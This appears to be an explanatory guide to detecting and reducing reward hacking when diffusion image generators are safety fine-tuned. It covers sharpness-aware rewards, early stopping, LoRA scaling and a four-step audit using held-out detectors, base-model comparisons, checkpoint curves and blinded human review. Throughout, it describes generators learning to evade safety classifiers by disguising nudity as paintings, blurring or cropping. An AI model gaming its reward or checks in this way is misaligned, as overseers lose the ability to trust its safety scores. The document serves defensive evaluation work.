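*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* treats reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack. In an ordinary attack, someone makes tiny changes to an image that flip a classifier's answer. In reward fine-tuning, the generator can learn similar changes by following the reward's gradient. A reward is "sharp" around an image if a small change to the image greatly lowers the score.

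The method replaces an image's reward with approximately the worst reward nearby:

$$\tilde{r}(x) = \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert < \rho} r(x + \delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert \nabla r(x) \rVert}\right).$$

The approximation takes one small step, of size $\rho$, in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. Suppose two images both score 0.9, but after that step one scores 0.3 and the other 0.85. Ordinary training rewards them equally, while the smoothed reward favours the second. The method also nudges the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward before it computes the update. To be favoured, an image then has to keep its score when both it and the generator change slightly.

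The paper tracked sharpness while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2, a human-preference reward. As sharpness rose, scores from two other preference models fell, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated.

In fine-tuning with AlignProp, another method that follows the reward's gradient, smoothing raised the training reward from 24.93 to 32.02 on one set of prompts. The score from ImageReward, which was not used in training, also rose, from 0.03 to 0.53. In a study with 17 people, images from smoothed runs on two newer generators won 57 to 68 percent of comparisons, though the paper describes this study as too small for firm conclusions.

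Smoothing should help more against computed noise than against a painted nude. A developer can check this before training by applying the same small step to disguised images from the audit. If those images still get low harm scores, smoothing won't penalise them.

Safety classifiers are also vulnerable to computed noise. If a tiny change can make the classifier call almost any image harmful, the worst nearby score will be bad even for images of clothed figures. The smoothed reward might then barely separate safe images from harmful ones, so the developer would have to choose $\rho$ carefully. Each update also needs extra gradient calculations, and the method as tested cannot use a moderation service that returns only a score.

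Heavy dropout, which randomly switches off most of the reward model, did not stop Clark and colleagues' images from collapsing. It probably would not keep a generator from evading a safety classifier either, because a classifier that learned mainly from photographs has the same gap in its training whichever parts are switched off.

### Stopping early and scaling back

Early stopping ends training before reward hacking takes over. Liang and colleagues added a second reward, but shortcuts still dominated eventually, so they also recommend stopping early. Ye and colleagues cut their runs from 256 iterations to 128 for the main comparison. After 256 iterations, voters had preferred the original model's videos to those from DanceGRPO and from FlowGRPO at two penalty strengths.

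Stopping training early is easy, but the developer can't use the reward to decide when to stop. In safety training, people would have to judge samples from saved versions of the model, including images that pass the classifier.

Stopping training too soon can also leave more harm. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the person in the picture became fully clothed only after hundreds of steps. If a generator first learns to disguise nudes as paintings and later learns to clothe them, stopping early would leave it producing painted nudes. Early stopping helps against evasion only when further training makes disguises more common, and even then the best saved version may be far from safe.

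LoRA scaling weakens the effect of fine-tuning after training, by multiplying the small weight update that LoRA learned by a number $\alpha$ below 1. Clark and colleagues tried KL penalties, early stopping and LoRA scaling to reduce overfitting to the reward, and found that LoRA scaling worked best. They used $\alpha = 0.75$. A developer can compare several scales without retraining, whereas each new KL weight requires a full training run.

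This approach suits a beauty reward because the original model's pictures are acceptable, so moving partway back towards them is safe. On an unsafe prompt, moving back brings the output closer to the original nudity. Scaling might restore the colours and detail that safety training damaged on harmless prompts, but it cannot undo a disguise while keeping the clothes. The developer would have to measure harm again at the chosen scale. For a downloadable model, the developer should also merge the scaled addition into the main weights, since anyone who receives it as a separate file can set $\alpha$ to zero.

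## Testing a finished model for hidden harmful content

A good score from the training classifier can't show that a finished model is safe, because the model may have learned to make the harmful images that the classifier misses. A more reliable test has four steps, roughly in order of cost. The developer scores the model's images with a detector not used in training, compares them with the base model's images, tracks the results across saved versions of the model, and has people review the images that pass.

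All four steps need prompts that were not used in training. For example, He and colleagues look for reward hacking with 200 unseen prompts in 11 categories. A safety test also needs different kinds of harmful prompts. *GEM* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts from flow-matching generators, tests nudity on six sets of prompts. These include plain requests, such as "a photo of a naked person", and three sets designed to get past Stable Diffusion's safety measures.

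### Step one: a held-out detector

A held-out detector is a safety classifier that was not used during fine-tuning. If the model has learned to exploit a weakness that only the training classifier has, the held-out detector should still flag many of the model's images.

Han and Lee provide the fullest example. The safety score in their reward weights NudeNet at 0.4 and OpenAI's moderation service at 0.6. Testing only with those two detectors would be circular, so they also used Q16. They tested on 647 I2P prompts that cover seven kinds of harm and were not used in training, and on adversarial versions they made of the same prompts. The table gives the share of images that each test counted as unsafe, with and without their steering network.

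| Generator and prompts | Training detectors, without steering | Training detectors, with steering | Q16, without steering | Q16, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, ordinary | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, adversarial | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
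| Stable Diffusion 3.0, ordinary | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, adversarial | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary prompts, the unsafe share fell by 20 points according to the training detectors and by 23 according to Q16. If the steering network had mainly exploited the training detectors, Q16's figure should have fallen much less. (The 0.21 may be slightly too high, since the rates for the seven kinds of harm average 0.19, but with 647 images the sampling error is about three points either way.)

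This is good evidence about the steering network but weaker evidence about ordinary safety fine-tuning, because the generator itself was not trained. The steering network has only about 800,000 weights, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it sets a single number nine times per picture, so there is no obvious way for it to learn to turn a photographic nude into an oil painting.

The totals also don't show whether the detectors flagged the same images. The training detectors and Q16 might have flagged the same fifth of the images, or they might have flagged two separate fifths. If the fifths were separate, about 41 percent of the images were unsafe by at least one test. It would be more informative to report how many of the images that passed the training detectors were then flagged by Q16.

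The published numbers are also oddly regular. Q16's figure is exactly two points above the training detectors' figure in all 24 comparisons, which cover the unsteered generators and five competing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0. Han and Lee attribute the differences to Q16's different cut-off and coverage, but that doesn't explain why the gap is constant. They plan to release the moderation scores, which should make this easier to check.

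Agreement between detectors is weak evidence if they share weaknesses. Q16 has a poor record on sexual images, and Han and Lee don't report its results by type of harm, so their check is probably a better test for violence than for nudity. Their combined score can also miss nudity. An image counts as unsafe above 0.5, but NudeNet can contribute at most 0.4, so a nude that NudeNet detects with complete confidence still counts as safe unless the moderation service gives it a score of about 0.17 or more.

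*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives a partial measure of how often moderation services miss such images. It compared three moderation tools with human labels for 1,500 pictures from five generators. At a cut-off of 0.5, OpenAI's service caught 30.4 percent of the sexual images (95 percent interval 24.0 to 37.6). Amazon's Rekognition caught 70.7 percent, with more false alarms, and ShieldGemma 2 caught 20.1 percent.

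AUROC summarizes a detector's scores as the chance that a random harmful image gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. OpenAI's service reached 0.92 on sexual content, so a lower cut-off would have caught many more images. ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.50, although it had done reasonably well on the sexual images in *UnsafeBench*. A developer who chose it as the held-out detector for nudity because of that benchmark could have learned almost nothing from its scores. Developers therefore need to check the held-out detector against human labels on images from the model under test.

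Han and Lee also tested the probe, a small network that stands in for the two slow detectors during training. Its AUROC was 0.96 on pictures from the untouched generator and 0.94 on steered ones, and its average error rose from 0.03 to 0.04. When the researchers attacked the whole system by optimising a disturbance during generation, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.83 and it missed 17 percent of unsafe cases.

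Attacks can fool the probe, but training the steering network made the probe only slightly less accurate. This accuracy was measured against NudeNet and the moderation service, not against human judgments.

### Step two: the base model on the same prompts and seeds

A seed is a number that fixes the random noise that generation starts from. If the base model and the fine-tuned model use the same prompts, seeds and sampler settings, the differences between their pictures come from the fine-tuning. *Bi-Erasing* (2025) uses the seeds supplied with I2P's 4,703 prompts, and reports that SalUn prevented harmful images but produced content unrelated to the prompt. This supports the earlier finding that SalUn substitutes one subject for another.

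The developer can measure several properties of each pair of pictures:

| Property | How to measure it | Change that needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | Strength of fine edges | New pictures are blurrier, though the prompts don't ask for blur |
| Style | Ask a judge which picture looks more photographic, in both orders | New pictures look painted or drawn when the base model's were photographic |
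| Framing | Share of the picture that people fill, and which body parts are in view | New pictures cut off bodies more often |
| People | Count pictures with no recognisable person | People disappear from scenes that should include them |
| Prompt match | CLIP score against the prompt with its harmful words removed | The harmless part of the request is missing |

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports how many people appear in the images from its nudity test, alongside the usual safety scores. This count would expose a model that produces wood grain for every nudity prompt.

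Ban and colleagues used the style comparison as a veto during training. It works just as well for testing a finished model, unless the developer has already trained against it. In that case, the model may have learned to produce images that pass the judge, so the test needs a different judge or human reviewers.

Comparing pictures from the same prompt is important because harmful prompts can change a picture's style even without safety fine-tuning. Giakoumoglou and colleagues asked raters how convincingly each image could pass for a real photograph. Raters judged 63.3 percent of FLUX.1-dev's safe images clearly realistic, compared with 30.9 percent of its harmful ones. Someone who tested only a fine-tuned model might have attributed that difference to the fine-tuning.

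Automatic quality scores would not have revealed the drop. Scores from HPS and ImageReward, two models of human preference, had almost no correlation with the raters' judgments of realism (−0.09 and −0.01). Both models scored FLUX.1-dev's pictures higher for most kinds of harmful prompts than for safe ones.

A model's average score also doesn't show which prompts it fails on. Ban and colleagues trained two versions of FLUX.2-dev that did about equally well against the base model on 1,000 prompts. One clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. A safety tester should likewise look at individual prompts, especially those where the training classifier flagged the base model's picture but passed the fine-tuned model's.

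Using several seeds per prompt shows whether the model now draws the same thing every time. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* measures this with DreamSim, a network trained to match people's sense of visual similarity. DreamSim turns each picture into a vector $z$, here scaled to length 1, and the diversity of a model's pictures for one prompt is

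$$\text{Div} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,1 - z \cdot z'\,],$$

the average distance between two pictures drawn independently. If every nudity prompt led to the same clothed figure against the same wall, this would be close to zero. The base model's figure on the same prompts gives the scale.

The comparison should also include ordinary prompts. *GEM* runs the original and the edited model on 10,000 everyday captions. If the fine-tuned model produces both landscapes and portraits in a painted style, training has changed its style in general. If it switches to that style only when a prompt asks for nudity, it is more likely to be evading the classifier, and human reviewers should check those images first.

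The comparison shows what training changed, but none of these measurements shows whether people can still recognise the harm, so people have to interpret the change.

### Step three: reward and harm over the course of training

Developers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They can run the same test prompts through each checkpoint and plot the training reward next to an independent measure. If training is removing harm, the two should improve together. If the reward keeps improving after the independent measure has levelled off or reversed, the model was probably gaming the reward in the later stages of training.

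*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* plots such curves for rewards unrelated to safety. The model trained on HPS kept gaining on HPS while its pictures became less faithful to the prompts, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The models trained on an object detector or a prompt-matching reward improved on those rewards while measures of attractiveness and technical quality fell. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the reward also kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then declined.

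The plot's usefulness depends on the independent measure chosen. In the same experiments with HPS and the object detector, three other measures showed no steady upward trend, whichever reward the model trained on. The image-quality model MANIQA even scored the picture with artifacts higher in 122 of the 202 pairs in the ArtifactReward test. A steady MANIQA curve would therefore be poor evidence that safety training had left the images intact.

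Independent judges can contradict each other too, as NudeNet and Q16 did over the two models by Kumar and colleagues. Ban and colleagues had two AI models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, compare each fine-tuned generator with its base. These are the results for generators trained on a single preference reward:

| Training reward | Preferred to base, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Preferred to base, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
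| Ban and colleagues' preference model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |

The two judges rank the generators in opposite orders, so with only one judge, the developer would have confidently drawn a conclusion contradicted by the other judge's ranking.

A detector also stops being an independent measure once the developer uses it to pick a checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint may be the safest, or it may just be the one whose failures that detector misses. The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one detector and report results from another.

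The best curve for evasion would come from people judging the images that pass the classifier at each checkpoint, but small samples give imprecise estimates. If reviewers find 8 harmful images among 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent. With samples that size, reviewers would notice if disguised images made up most of the output, but they would probably miss a rise from 5 to 8 percent.

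### Step four: people review the images that pass

Only human review of the images that pass the classifier measures the evasion rate, the share of passed images that people judge harmful. Suppose a fine-tuned model makes 1,000 images from risky prompts, and the classifier flags 40. The developer draws a random sample of 300 from the 960 passed images, and reviewers judge 24 of them harmful. The estimated evasion rate is 24 out of 300, or 8%.

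The estimated evasion rate is 24 out of 300, or 8 percent. One standard 95 percent interval for a proportion $\hat{p}$ from a sample of $n$ is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

which here runs from about 5.4 to 11.6 percent. Applied to all 960 passed images, 8 percent is about 77 hidden harmful images, with a range of roughly 52 to 112. The classifier's own count would have suggested that only 4 percent of the model's images were harmful. If the 40 flagged images are all harmful too, the real figure is nearly 12 percent.

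This interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that the test prompts resemble what users will ask for. If users search hard for prompts that produce harmful images, the rate they see could be much higher.

### Repeating the audit on the base model

An evasion rate of 8 percent doesn't by itself show gaming. Based on the figures in Giakoumoglou and colleagues, OpenAI's service passed about 1,440 of the 1,500 images as free of sexual content, but raters found sexual content in roughly 125 of those 1,440, or about 9 percent. The service missed this many even though nothing suggests that anyone had trained the five generators against it.

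So the developer has to run the same audit on the base model, with the same prompts, seeds and reviewers. Suppose the classifier flags 600 of the base model's 1,000 images, and reviewers again find 24 harmful images in a sample of 300 that it passed. Assume for simplicity that every flagged image is harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Evasion rate | Hidden harmful images | All harmful images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
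| Base model | 600 | 400 | 8% | 32 | 632 |
| Fine-tuned model | 40 | 960 | 8% | 77 | 117 |

The evasion rate is the same for both models, but the number of hidden harmful images has more than doubled. The base model's range of about 22 to 47 doesn't overlap with the fine-tuned model's range of 52 to 112, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Flagged images fell by 560 and harmful images by 515, so about 92 percent of the apparent improvement is real. The fine-tuned model is far safer than the base model, but it has also gamed the classifier a little.

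Comparing the two models' images prompt by prompt makes the search more efficient. In this example, the classifier flagged the base model's image but passed the fine-tuned model's image for at least 560 prompts, and any newly disguised harm is most likely to be in that group. Reviewers can sample the group more heavily, as long as the final estimate weights each group by its actual size.

### Blinding and a written policy

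Reviewers should not know which model made an image or whether the classifier passed it. Someone who expects the fine-tuned model to be safe may overlook a faint figure, and someone looking for disguised nudity may see it in a curtain. Shuffling flagged and passed images from both models into one batch prevents most of this bias. The batch should also include some images whose correct labels are known, to measure how often reviewers make mistakes.

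Those mistakes matter when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly call a share $f$ of harmless images harmful and miss a share $m$ of harmful ones, the corrected rate is

$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - f}{1 - f - m}.$$

Correcting for a 2 percent false alarm rate and a 10 percent miss rate lowers the observed 8 percent to 6.8 percent, or about 65 hidden images instead of 77. If the true rate were zero, false alarms would still cause about six of the 300 sampled images to be flagged as harmful.

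The policy has to define where harm begins. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used four levels for each type of harm: safe, mild, moderate and extreme. An image is mild if a viewer needs some interpretation to see the connection to harm, and moderate if a reasonable viewer would recognise the harm. Raters were also told to consider how graphic the image was and whether it seemed to promote what it showed.

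The results change considerably depending on whether mild cases count as harmful. On prompts for explicit sexual content, 47.6 percent of the images were harmful if mild cases count and 38.4 percent if they don't. OpenAI's service caught 30.4 percent of sexual images when mild cases count as harmful and 44.4 percent when they count as safe. In a test for evasion, many blurred or cropped images will be rated mild, so the developer should report both sets of results.

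### When reviewers disagree

Using that written scale, eight raters agreed very well on sexual content and violence, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.85 for both (1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on hate speech (0.61) and stereotypes (0.62). All eight shared a Greek cultural background, which may have raised the agreement.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited a much more varied set of 637 raters, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. People from 20 to 30 demographic groups rated each of 1,000 image and prompt pairs, and overall reliability was only 0.24. The researchers chose pairs on which trained raters were split, so ordinary images should cause less disagreement, but disguised images are more like the contested ones.

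The varied raters also found harm that trained raters and the classifiers LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma all tended to miss, mostly in images involving bias. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) likewise found the most disagreement between experts and other raters on bias, and less on sexual or violent content. A few expert reviewers may be enough to audit for nudity, but they could badly undercount hateful images.

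A majority vote can be the wrong way to settle disputes about disguised content. If one reviewer in five notices a body in what looks like a pattern of leaves, the other four may not have seen it. They should be able to look again after that person has pointed it out. If all five see the body and still disagree about whether it breaks the policy, the policy is unclear, and more votes won't fix that. An "unsure" option, which Rastogi and colleagues provided, helps separate these cases.

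### Protecting the reviewers

Reviewing hundreds of harmful images can be distressing. Rastogi and colleagues hid each image until the rater chose to view or skip it, gave each rater only about 50 pairs, encouraged breaks and pointed to sources of support. The average session lasted 37 minutes.

Some of these protections affect the measurement. Their raters saw the prompt before deciding whether to open the image. This gave them fair warning, but it would spoil a test of what people recognise without help. A short content label such as "may contain nudity" reveals less, provided every image in the batch carries the same label. Skipped images are unlikely to be a random sample, so the developer should count them separately rather than as harmless.

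Permanent blurring or greyscale is a bad idea in this audit because it could hide the details being tested. Blurring that reviewers can remove is a better compromise, since it barely affected accuracy in the study by Das and colleagues.

### Reading the four results together

Most fine-tuned models will show a mix of outcomes, and the mix may differ between nudity and violence, so the developer should read the results for each type of harm separately. When reviewers disagree with the automatic tests about whether an image is harmful, the reviewers' judgment should count for more.

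| Likely outcome | Held-out detector | Comparison with the base model | Across checkpoints | Human review of passed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Flags fall about as much as the training classifier's | Same scene, style and sharpness, without the harmful part | Reward and human-judged safety improve together | Hidden harm no more common than in the base model's output, and the rest of the request is there |
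| Evasion | Flags fall less, unless the detector has the same weakness | More blur, paint or tight cropping on harmful prompts | Reward improves while human-judged harm levels off or rises | More hidden harmful images than from the base model |
| Destruction | Flags fall | Sharpness and prompt match drop, and people become unrecognisable | Reward improves while image quality falls | Little harm, but many unusable images |
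| Substitution | Flags fall | Pictures stay sharp, but the requested people or objects are missing | Reward improves and quality holds, while prompt match falls | Little harm, but the wrong subject |
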